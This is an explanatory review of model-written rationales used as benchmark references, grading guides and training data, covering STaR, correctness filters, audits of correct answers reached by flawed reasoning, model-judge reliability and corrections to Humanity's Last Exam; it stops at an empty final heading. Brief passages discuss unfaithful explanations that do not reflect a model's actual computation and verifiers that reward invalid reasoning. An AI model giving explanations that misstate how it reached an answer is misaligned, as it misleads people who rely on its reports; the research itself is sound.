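# Unreliable model-written rationales as references for evaluating reasoning and as training data

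## What model-written rationales are and where they serve as references

A language model can answer a question and also write out the steps that lead to the answer. Researchers call this text a rationale, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Benchmark builders publish rationales as worked solutions, graders give them to other models as a marking guide, and developers train new models and automatic scorers on them. In each case, the rationale is a reference that people or programs rely on when they judge or produce other text. Often the only check on a rationale is whether its final answer matches an answer key, and faulty reasoning can pass that check.

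### Valid and faithful reasoning

Take the question "Which ocean borders the country that contains Machu Picchu?" The correct answer is the Pacific. Two rationales reach it:

- Machu Picchu is in Peru. Peru's coast lies on the Pacific. So the answer is the Pacific.
- Machu Picchu is in Ecuador. Ecuador's coast lies on the Pacific. So the answer is the Pacific.

A *rationale* is written reasoning in support of an answer, whether the writer produced it before or after learning that answer. It is *valid* if its factual claims are true and its steps follow from one another and lead to the answer. The Peru rationale is valid. The Ecuador rationale is invalid because its opening claim is false, even though Ecuador does have a Pacific coast and the conclusion follows. A rationale can also be invalid when all its statements are true. For example, "Machu Picchu stands in the Andes, the Pacific is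 the largest ocean, so the answer is the Pacific" is invalid because nothing in it connects the ruins to a coast.

A rationale's *step error rate* is the share of its judged steps that contain an error. The rate depends partly on how the checker divides the text into steps. For the Ecuador rationale, it is one half if the checker judges only the two factual statements, and one third if the checker also counts the conclusion as a step.

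A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer, whereas its validity depends on how the text relates to the world. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and pointed out that either can occur without the other. Faithfulness and validity can also occur separately. If a model arrives at "the Pacific" through a loose statistical link between South American landmarks and that ocean, but prints the Peru rationale, that rationale is valid but unfaithful. The Ecuador rationale is invalid, but it is faithful if the model's computation really did go through Ecuador.

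A reader can use an atlas to check which rationale is valid, but cannot tell by reading them which is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgements of quality, because such judgements reflect plausibility. Plausibility also makes a bad reference hard to spot. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the appearance of coherence, whether or not the underlying reasoning is valid. The Ecuador rationale looks as good as the other one to anyone who does not know where Machu Picchu is.

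*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness and validity as separate targets for evaluation. Which one matters more depends on how the rationale is used. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation could do great harm there. Someone who uses a worked solution to mark an exam needs the solution to be right, and how the model produced it makes little difference to the marking. Validity therefore matters more when a text serves as a reference, with some complications when the text is training data.

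A *gold reference* is a solution or label that competent people have checked and that scoring treats as correct. A *silver reference* is a model-written solution or label used in place of a gold one without full human checking. The Peru rationale is gold if a geographer has read and approved it. Either rationale is silver if it comes straight from a model and a program has checked only the word "Pacific" against an answer key.

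Gold references can contain errors. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems with questions and solutions written by people. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the written solution goes from 8 dozen to 96 cookies to 6 each. The team estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain breaking errors. They based their quality control on whether workers agreed about the answers, which gives better assurance that the final 6 is correct than that the steps before it are. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ideal by collecting homework and exam problems that university instructors had used repeatedly, with solutions the instructors provided and verified.

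### Writing with and without the answer

In *answer-blind generation*, the prompt contains only the question, so the model has to generate both the reasoning and an answer. In *answer-conditioned generation*, the prompt also contains the correct answer and a request for reasoning that leads to it. If Q is the question, A the answer and R the rationale, answer-blind generation samples from P(R | Q), and answer-conditioned generation samples from P(R | Q, A).

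*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that rationales written with the answer given (answer-conditioned rationales) follow a different distribution from those written without it. A model trained on answer-conditioned rationales will later have to reason without the answer, under a distribution it was not trained on. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits answer-conditioning into showing the model the answer and instructing it to argue toward that answer. A prompt can include the answer without that instruction.

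After either kind of generation, developers commonly apply a *correctness filter*, which keeps a rationale only if its final answer matches the answer key. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key; for code, it runs tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that rule-based checkers can reject answers equivalent to the right one. The Peru and Ecuador rationales both pass the filter. After answer-conditioned generation, the filter has even fewer wrong answers to remove, because the prompt already contained the answer and the rationale need only repeat it.

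### The self-taught reasoner

The usual method for combining these pieces comes from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". It uses a loop designed to teach a model step-by-step reasoning from a dataset that has answers but no written reasoning.

1. Start with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples that include rationales. For CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, they used ten.
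2. Put the worked examples in front of each question and let the model generate a rationale followed by an answer.
3. Compare the answers with the key. Keep the rationales that reached the right answer and discard the rest.
4. For the questions that the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and generate again. For a question about where grapes go just before the checkout, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the option "grocery cart". Keep the new rationale if it ends at the keyed answer.
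5. Remove the hint from the stored example, so that the training text looks as if the model had produced the rationale unaided.
6. Fine-tune the model, that is, continue its training, on the rationales from both rounds. Each time, begin again from the original pretrained model and not from the latest copy, to avoid overfitting.
7. Return to step 2 with the newly trained model, and stop when performance levels off.

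Zelikman and colleagues call the hinted round "rationalization". They added it because the model otherwise stops improving. A question the model never answers correctly contributes no training text, so the model gets no training on the questions it fails.

They also give the loop a mathematical reading. Treat the rationale r as a hidden step between question x and answer y, so that p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r), with the sum running over all possible rationales. The reward is 1 if the generated answer ŷ equals the keyed answer y and 0 otherwise, and training aims to raise the expected reward J over the whole dataset. The gradient, which gives the direction of each training update, is

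∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ],

where r̂ is the generated rationale, E is the average over the model's samples, and the sum runs over the questions. STaR approximates this. The rationale appears in the part that training reinforces, log p(ŷ, r̂ | x), and is absent from the part that decides whether to reinforce it, 1(ŷ = y). So the Ecuador rationale earns the same reward as the Peru rationale.

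Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assumed that rationales leading to correct answers are of better quality than those leading to incorrect ones, and they counted it as an advantage that the method works "without needing to check new rationales' correctness". Because the assumption is only comparative, it can be true even if many of the rationales the filter keeps are invalid. With five answer options, a blind guess passes the filter one time in five.

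Their appendix gives examples of correct answers with bad reasoning behind them. In one question, Billy has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. In its rationale, the model states that people wait for flights at an airport, then concludes that Billy is at a train station. The rationale passes a correctness filter because "train station" is the keyed answer. The example comes from a version of the experiment in which some of the training text still contained hints, and the model had apparently learned that the hinted option is always correct. They left open the problem of how to remove bad reasoning in settings where guesses often succeed.

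Researchers have continued to use the recipe since it was tried on a small model. Lee and colleagues describe the blind half (sample, filter, fine-tune) as standard, and showing the answer when sampling fails as a common fix. Some later pipelines skip the blind attempt and generate every rationale from a question and its answer.

### Four uses of a rationale as a reference

According to *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, people generate answer-conditioned rationales for training, supervision and evaluation. In practice, both answer-blind and answer-conditioned rationales can serve as references in four places.

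A model-written rationale can serve as the reference solution in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare models. Many benchmarks score only the final answer, so a faulty worked solution does no direct damage if the answer key is correct, but it matters when the benchmark scores the steps. *MMReason* (2025), a benchmark that combines text and images, uses GPT-4o to split each response into steps, compare them with a multi-step reference solution, and mark each step as correct, incorrect or unverifiable; the score is the average over steps. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad-level problems with several images each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference rationales and people then verified them. If a false step survived in such a reference, a response that named Peru could lose a mark that one naming Ecuador would gain, even though both give the Pacific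 as the final answer.

A reference can also guide a *model judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed reference-guided grading, in which the judge receives a reference solution together with the responses. For mathematics and reasoning questions, they had the judge model answer the question independently and then put its answer in the grading prompt as the reference, so the same model produced the silver reference and did the grading. The reference may matter even more when a task has no answer key. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) instructs the judge to determine "which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference". A grader can also break a reference down into a rubric, a list of points that a good response should contain.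 A judge guided by the Ecuador rationale could mark sound reasoning as wrong, and a judge using a rubric drawn from it could award a point for the mistake.

When a rationale is used as a training target, a model learns to reproduce its text. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on text from another model, the teacher, or from an earlier copy of itself, as in STaR. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole target text, including the word "Ecuador". Li and colleagues note that a teacher's traces can pass on much besides answers, such as how to break a problem into parts, how to express uncertainty, and when to stop. A wrong rationale could therefore teach a false fact, or a habit of asserting whatever leads to the answer. Another concern, supported by experiments for some tasks, is that answer-conditioned rationales can harm a student even when every step looks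 plausible.

Lastly, model-written rationales serve as positive examples for training a *verifier*, a model that learns to score candidate solutions so that the best can be selected or rewarded. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those labels. At test time they sampled another 100 per problem and returned the one with the highest score. They warned that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and so are wrongly labelled correct. Their preferred verifier makes a prediction after every token (roughly a word or piece of a word), and the solution's single label applies to all of these predictions, including those made at false steps. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) treats this labelling rule as the baseline,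 counting any solution with a correct final answer as a positive example, whatever its reasoning.

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the verifier writes a rationale before it gives a verdict, so its training data contains model-written reasoning in both the solutions and the critiques of them. The answer checker that helps to select those critiques is imperfect, so the selection rule keeps critiques only from solutions where more than half of the critiques agree with the checker. A verifier that learns from invalid positives could give high scores to similar reasoning, and any model trained with those scores as a reward would then be rewarded for producing more of it.

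### Plentiful answer keys, scarce derivations

People accept these risks because the alternative is expensive. Peng and colleagues observe that expert-verified question-and-answer pairs are abundant, but the derivations that should go with them are scarce. *OMIBench* reports the same shortage for competition problems, for which most datasets provide final answers or brief sketches. Zelikman and colleagues found the other ways of getting rationales inadequate because hand annotation costs too much to repeat for every interesting problem, and automatic templates work only where someone already knows a general solution or can write reasonable rules of thumb.

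A program can compare a final answer with a key using very little computation, but checking a derivation takes a reader who understands the subject. This difference in effort grows with the number of solutions. Taking 100 samples for each of the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K produces 750,000 solutions. A computer can easily label them all by final answer, but reading them would occupy a team of mathematically competent people for a very long time, even though the problems are only grade-school arithmetic.

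Paying people to write explanations doesn't guarantee good text either. Zelikman and colleagues found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] more than 400 times in a crowdsourced set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. Other entries were just "The only answer that makes sense". A human-written reference therefore still needs a competent check before it counts as gold, and that check is the costly part whether a person or a model wrote the draft.

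## Audits of rationales that reach the right answer

Checking every rationale is impractical, so researchers check samples of model-written rationales that reach the right answer. They compare these with facts or reasoning that people have annotated and count how many are valid. In some audits the model has to work out the answer itself, and in others the prompt contains it.

### Explaining a known answer

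One can reasonably expect answer-conditioned rationales to be good, because explaining a known answer only requires retracing the steps that connect it to the question, while finding the answer can require a wide search. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* tests this expectation on two sets of *multi-hop* questions, which require chaining several facts together.

One set, HotpotQA, includes questions that require identifying an intermediate entity, such as Peru in the Machu Picchu question, and others that compare two things. According to *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two with the supporting facts and eight distractors. HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences, but these can include details irrelevant to the answer, so an additional annotation called R4C spells out the derivation, the intermediate facts that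 lead from question to answer. The other set, MuSiQue, joins single-step questions into chains of two to four steps. Its distractors are harder to rule out because they come from paragraphs that support related questions.

The researchers first gave each model only the questions and separated those it answered correctly from the rest. They then supplied the correct answer, with or without supporting evidence, asked for an explanation, and compared it with the annotated reasoning.

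Rationales frequently failed to match the reference reasoning even on questions that the model had answered correctly. This is evidence against the assumption that a model that gets the answer also knows the reasons for it. A developer would be relying on that assumption if they tried to screen out unreliable rationales by keeping answer-conditioned ones only for questions that the model can answer unaided.

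Supporting evidence helped substantially on HotpotQA/R4C, but its effect on MuSiQue was weaker and less consistent, possibly because MuSiQue's evidence is less complete. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) used a model judge to examine 6,401 steps from MuSiQue. In 27.3 percent of them, a search system had found the annotated paragraph, but the paragraph did not contain the fact required for that step. A model explaining an answer from such a paragraph has to supply the missing fact from memory. MuSiQue's chains are also longer, so a rationale has more steps that can go wrong.

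In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) found a similar benefit from evidence when models had to find the answer themselves. Supplying the relevant text raised three small models' reasoning scores by 0.51 to 0.93 standard deviations on HotpotQA, but hardly at all on ARC, a set of science questions.

Giving a model only the correct answer seems to help much less. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, ran four recent models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. They scored the resulting rationales automatically on 125 problems from each of four datasets. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension set, all four models improved, but the main scores rose by only one or two hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. On GSM8K's math problems, the scores stayed the same or fell slightly. They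 also had the models look for wrong steps in existing solutions. Knowing the answer made a statistically significant difference in only one of twelve comparisons, and that difference was negligible. They conclude that uncertainty about the answer does not cause the flaws. The evidence on written rationales is fairly weak, though, because the automatic scores cover qualities such as informativeness and grammar and do not directly test whether a step is true.

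### Kinds of error

Incorrect rationales in *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* commonly omitted key facts, followed defective reasoning paths, or added noisy extra reasoning. For example, "Machu Picchu is in Peru, so the answer is the Pacific" omits the fact that Peru's coast is on the Pacific. A rationale that reaches the same answer by way of Ecuador follows a defective path.

*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024), an audit of Meta's Llama-2 7B, includes an example of noise in a rationale. The question is what will probably happen after farmers have hunted the local hawks until none are left. The rationale reaches the keyed answer, that mice and rats will multiply, but along the way it includes claims that the chickens had to compete with other predators for food, that their numbers fell, and that they would have less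 disease because there were fewer of them to catch it.

Some of these faults leave a rationale valid. A redundant but true remark does not break the derivation, and a reader can often supply an omitted fact. The step error rate also excludes omissions, because it counts only written steps. Ling and colleagues therefore distinguish flaws within a step from flaws in how the steps fit together, where each step may look right but the rationale omits necessary steps or adds unnecessary ones. A checker that reads one step at a time cannot easily detect the second kind.

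Kawabata and Sugawara read 100 rejected rationales from each of three datasets and sorted their errors into factual and logical ones. In StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, 46 percent had only logical errors, 15 percent had only factual errors, and 31 percent had both. A tool that checked only facts would have missed nearly half of these rationales. In DROP, where the model has to pull information out of a passage and often calculate with it, 22 percent had only logical errors and 35 percent had only factual ones.

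### How often it happens, and in which models

One StrategyQA question asks whether US Supreme Court justices have longer terms than most senators. In one rationale, Llama-2 7B wrote that justices serve for life and senators for six years, so the answer is yes. In another, it wrote that justices serve for nine months, which it said was longer than a senator's six years, and again answered yes. Of all the solutions Kawabata and Sugawara collected, 59 percent had the correct answer. Given the annotated facts for each question, GPT-4 judged only 19 percent of the solutions with correct answers to have valid rationales.

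Advani's audit covers slightly newer models of about the same size: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Averaged over three tasks, 50 to 69 percent of each model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. The rate was 67.9 percent on HotpotQA, the worst task, and 55.4 percent on GSM8K. In one illustration, a model asked for 15 percent of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and reports the result as 12. That is the right answer, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16.

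The exact percentages depend on Advani's scoring rule. Three model judges gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a rationale counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. Under this rule, a five-step rationale with one completely wrong step passes because it averages exactly 0.8, but a two-step rationale with one partly flawed step fails because it averages 0.75.

On some tasks, stronger models much less often reach the right answer with a flawed rationale. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with backgrounds in olympiad mathematics graded more than 5,000 model-written proofs. On a subset of 112 contest problems with a final answer, the judges read only solutions with the correct answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 percent of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 percent.

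Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated how often the judges themselves were wrong. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4 percent of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²,

which gives *p* ≈ 5 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, because two people may well overlook the same subtle gap. Most disagreements did in fact arise because a judge had overlooked an error, which suggests that the true losses are larger than the reported ones.

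Results look worse on other mathematical tasks. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on olympiad-level inequalities fell by up to 65.5 percent when model judges checked the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI's o1 scored below 10 percent when graded this way.

The most careful figures for 2026 come from a narrow task. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models to judge definitions from an international vocabulary standard as true or false and explain why. Some definitions were genuine, and the researchers had altered others by removing a phrase or swapping key words. For example, they cut "of a neural network" from the definition of *hyperparameter*, leaving "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained". For each model, they then read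 the explanations for 50 correct acceptances, 50 correct rejections and 100 wrong verdicts, making 1,200 human judgements in total. They counted a correct rejection as badly reasoned if, for instance, the model objected to something other than the actual fault.

| Model | Genuine definitions accepted | Of these, badly reasoned | Falsified definitions rejected | Of these, badly reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
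| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 0% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 37.8% | 2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 32.9% | 16% | 89.6% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 16% | 96.2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 22.2% | 20% | 92.1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 20% | 63.0% | 12% |

"With reasoning" means that the model is trained to generate intermediate text before its visible reply. Reasoning made almost no difference to how many falsified definitions GPT-5.2 caught, but the number of bad explanations in the sample fell to zero. With 50 explanations per cell, the true rate of bad explanations could still be as high as about 6 percent.

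The models' rates are also based on different sets of definitions. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted only a third of the genuine definitions, so its perfect record covers that third. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted three quarters of them, probably including many that are harder to justify. It also tended to accept definitions in general, and often identified what was missing from a falsified definition but still called the definition correct. A model with this tendency will get many genuine definitions right without good reasons.

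Across these audits, the share of right answers with flawed rationales fell from about four in five for Llama-2 7B to between none and one in five for the 2025 and 2026 models in the terminology study. The improvement is large but uneven, and the tasks differ too much for the figures to form a trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model running without reasoning, explained its correct verdicts better than Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer can't infer the quality of a model's rationales from its size or general reputation.

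### Lucky answers

Part of the gap between Llama-2 7B and later models may come from the question format, since a model that reasons badly still has an even chance of answering a yes/no question correctly.

On StrategyQA, the model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly, and 19 percent of those correct answers had valid rationales, so about 11 percent of all its solutions were valid. If it had guessed at random on the other 89 percent, it would have gotten half of them right, for an overall score of about 56 percent, close to its actual score. Guessing could therefore account for nearly all of the right answers with invalid rationales. On open questions, where a guess almost never succeeds, the same model with the same share of valid solutions would have had few right answers, and most of them would have had valid rationales. The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the question format,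 so it would be a mistake to apply it to tasks with open answers.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) also found correct answers accompanied by wrong reasoning. It sorted models' faulty outputs, meaning those with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning, or both. On one set of true/false questions, about 96 percent of the faulty outputs from Google's Gemma combined a correct choice with wrong reasoning. Multiple-choice questions also let models reach the correct option despite errors. The result of a slightly wrong calculation could still be closest to the correct option, and models sometimes correctly chose "Something else" after their reasoning had gone wrong.

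Kawabata and Sugawara thought that models were less likely to be right by luck on DROP, because flawed arithmetic rarely produces the right number. But lucky guesses can't explain every case of flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Many HotpotQA answers are names or dates, which are hard to guess, yet Advani found more flawed reasoning there than on the other tasks. In multi-hop questions, one paragraph is often enough to find the answer, so a model can be right without making the connection the question was meant to test.

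### Several valid paths

An audit can also err in the other direction, by rejecting good reasoning. Suppose that the reference for the Machu Picchu question consists of two facts: Machu Picchu is in Peru, and Peru borders the Pacific. A model writes:

> Machu Picchu is in the same country as the city of Lima. Lima lies on the Pacific coast. So the country borders the Pacific.

Each statement is true and the conclusion follows, so the rationale is valid. It never mentions Peru, though, and contains neither of the reference facts. A program or judge that looks for those facts would give it a score of zero.

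GPT-4 could make the same mistake in the StrategyQA audit, because its instructions were to reject any explanation with claims that the supplied evidence did not mention, and to prefer "False" when in doubt. The rationale above would fail if the evidence did not mention Lima. In practice, this strictness seems to have caused few wrongful rejections. Kawabata and Sugawara read the rejected rationales themselves and found no error in 3 percent of those from StrategyQA, 7 percent from ARC and 10 percent from DROP. If the StrategyQA figure also holds for rejected rationales with correct answers, counting the error-free ones as valid would raise the valid share from 19 to about 21 percent.

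*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* compares rationales with reference reasoning, so it is open to the same objection. A rationale that does not match the reference may still be valid, so the share of mismatches is probably higher than the share of invalid rationales. But the omissions and defective paths found in the paper give enough reason to doubt that most of the mismatches are valid alternatives.

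Mathematics problems often have several valid solutions. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to contest problems, grouped them by technique, and asked models to solve the same problem by each technique in turn. Matching every attempt against a single worked solution would make no sense here. Their correctness check can pass any sound solution because it compares only the final answer with a key, then asks a model whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact.

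### Models as graders

That check still depends on a model's judgement, as do most large audits. Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions, settled the disagreements by hand, and found it 93.5 percent accurate. That figure would not reflect errors that both models missed.

For the StrategyQA audit, the authors graded 100 rationales themselves and compared their verdicts with GPT-4's. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both had judged 19 percent of the rationales valid, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 88 of the 100, with roughly six disagreements in each direction. GPT-4's overall rate would match the authors', but the authors would have rejected about six of the 19 rationales it accepted. GPT-4's verdicts could therefore still be used to estimate how common bad rationales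 are, but they would be less reliable for picking out individual good ones.

Newer graders may raise fewer false alarms. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector checked 180 responses that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged as containing wrong steps and confirmed that all of them did. The inspector started from the step the model had flagged, which may have made agreement more likely.

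Graders can also be too lenient. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on o3 gave credit to proofs whose sections and lemmas resembled the marking rubric, even when the central claim was false.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* compared a model judge with medical experts on rationales from 12 models. When the judge called a rationale correct, the experts agreed about 85 percent of the time. In one case, the judge marked down a rationale for omitting information that the experts found in it. In another, it gave credit for a tentative line of thought that the rationale later rejected.

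Two model judges can also disagree. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet labelled the same 236 of GPT-5.2's explanations for correct exam answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on the kind of reasoning expressed and 0.42 on whether the explanation was faithful. No clinician had checked the labels, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

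## Inspections of released benchmarks and training sets

Researchers have also inspected reference material that others were already using to score or train models. The largest inspection covers Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. People supplied its answers and rationales, so its error rates provide a human baseline for judging model-written references. The baseline is useful because a model-written reference with errors is not necessarily worse than the human-written one it would replace.

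### Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered questions from subject experts and screened out those that leading models could already answer. Reviewers then read the submissions, but they could skip fully checking a rationale if it would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is very little time to check a research-level derivation, so for many rationales the author was probably the only person who had followed every step.

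In July 2025, Andrew White of FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for science, published a review titled "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong". Phan and colleagues responded that their own expert reviews found a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent figure rises to 25 percent if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question count as disputed, so part of the gap between the two reviews may come from the counting rule.

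Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined the whole benchmark. They judged the problem, the answer and the rationale of each question separately.

In the first stage, outside specialists assessed each component. Several leading models also attempted each problem eight times, to show where their answers differed from the answer key. In-house experts then reviewed this evidence and kept a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds to think its problem and answer were sound. Disagreement from the models could prompt another review but could not decide the outcome by itself.

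The second stage dealt with questions that looked repairable. Two independent teams of experts each proposed corrections, models suggested more, and in-house experts chose among or combined these proposals. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could objectively determine what was correct.

They kept 668 questions as they were (27 percent), revised 1,143 (46 percent) and left 689 marked as uncertain (28 percent). The revised and uncertain questions make up about three quarters of the benchmark, but they are not necessarily all wrong. The uncertain group includes questions from fields where the team attempted no repairs, and others that need specialists the team did not have. Among the revised questions, the team changed the problem, the answer or both in 624, so the other 519 apparently needed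 work only on their rationales.

About 25 percent of the benchmark's questions had a defect in the problem or the answer, and another 21 percent had a defective rationale but a problem and answer that needed no change. The 21 percent figure is probably too low, because a question with a faulty rationale could still be placed in the unchanged group. The 25 percent figure includes some fairly minor faults. In computer science, for example, 92 percent of the defects in problem statements were errors of notation or terminology.

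Even so, these rates are far above the 2 percent that Cobbe and colleagues gave as an upper estimate for breaking errors in GSM8K's grade-school problems. Human references seem to become much less reliable as questions get harder to check. A smaller inspection, reported in the dataset card for *GAIA-Verified*, found an intermediate rate, with defects in 27 of the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Nine of the 27 had a wrong answer that could be corrected, and the other 18 could not be repaired.

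### Defects in the rationales

Among the questions that failed the first stage, reviewers labelled the rationale invalid more often than any other component. The difference between problem statements and rationales was largest in biology and medicine, where reviewers accepted more than 90 percent of the problem statements but rejected most of the rationales.

Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects into ten types:

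| Type | Defect in the rationale |
|---|---|
| 1. Non-redundancy violation | Includes steps that make no difference to the conclusion |
| 2. Circular reasoning | Depends on the claim it is meant to establish |
| 3. Empirical soundness violation | Contradicts established facts |
| 4. Logical inconsistency | Contains parts that conflict with each other |
| 5. Domain misapplication | Applies a rule where it does not hold |
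| 6. Overconfidence bias | States incorrect reasoning with unjustified certainty |
| 7. Missing prerequisite | Omits a critical assumption or condition |
| 8. Deceptive similarity | Looks correct but contains a subtle error |
| 9. Multi-solution inconsistency | Offers solution paths that lead to different conclusions |
| 10. Format semantic error | Contains errors of notation or expression that affect the meaning |

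A human expert wrote an incorrect solution to one computer science question about speculative decoding. This technique speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose each token and a target model accept or reject it. The question was how often the target accepts the proposals if the same model plays both roles. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and P_target/P_draft. With identical models the ratio is 1, so the target accepts every proposal. The expert's original solution gave a rate below 1, reasoning that graphics chips run the two roles with different routines and so produce slightly different numbers. This hardware effect is real, but the question was about the algorithm.

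A database question asked for the cost of joining two tables without storing intermediate results. The solution missed this prerequisite and reduced the size of the tables first, as if the query could store the filtered versions. Every step might look right to a reader who had forgotten the prerequisite.

The frequencies are harder to interpret. Format semantic errors made up 63 percent of the rationale defects in computer science and about 40 percent in chemistry. Zhai and colleagues describe the leading type in mathematics (40 percent) and in biology and medicine (42 percent) inconsistently. They call it "Information Missing", which is their name for a defect in problem statements, and conclude that incomplete reasoning is more common than contradiction. In their appendix, however, they identify it as type 3, which in their list means that the reasoning contradicts established facts. They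 also give the share of this type in physics as 43 percent in one place and 25 percent in another.

The label matters because a knowledgeable reader can often fill a gap, whereas a false claim makes the rationale invalid. Until someone counts the released annotations again, the finding that many rationales are defective is safer to rely on than the ranking of the defects.

### The effect on scores

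Zhai and colleagues ran models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the original and corrected versions to measure how much the errors had distorted results. They say they compared eight models, and they report full results for seven, each averaged over five attempts per question. The scores below are percentages for questions without images. The last two columns cover only questions with a corrected problem or answer.

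| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
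| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the corrected questions, and most rose by 8 to 10 points on the full benchmark. These results are consistent because a gain of about 34 points on a quarter of the questions adds 8 to 9 points overall. The models stayed in the same order on the full benchmark because the errors had lowered their scores by similar amounts, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the corrected questions alone.

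The models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better after the corrections. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the two, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions. Many of its confident "mistakes" had apparently been right answers marked against a wrong key. Confident answers that disagree with the key are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for mislabelled questions. There are also statistical methods for finding them.

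None of these gains came from correcting rationales, because the standard scoring of Humanity's Last Exam uses only the problem and the final answer. The defects in the other 519 revised questions therefore did not affect the scores.

### A machine-generated training set

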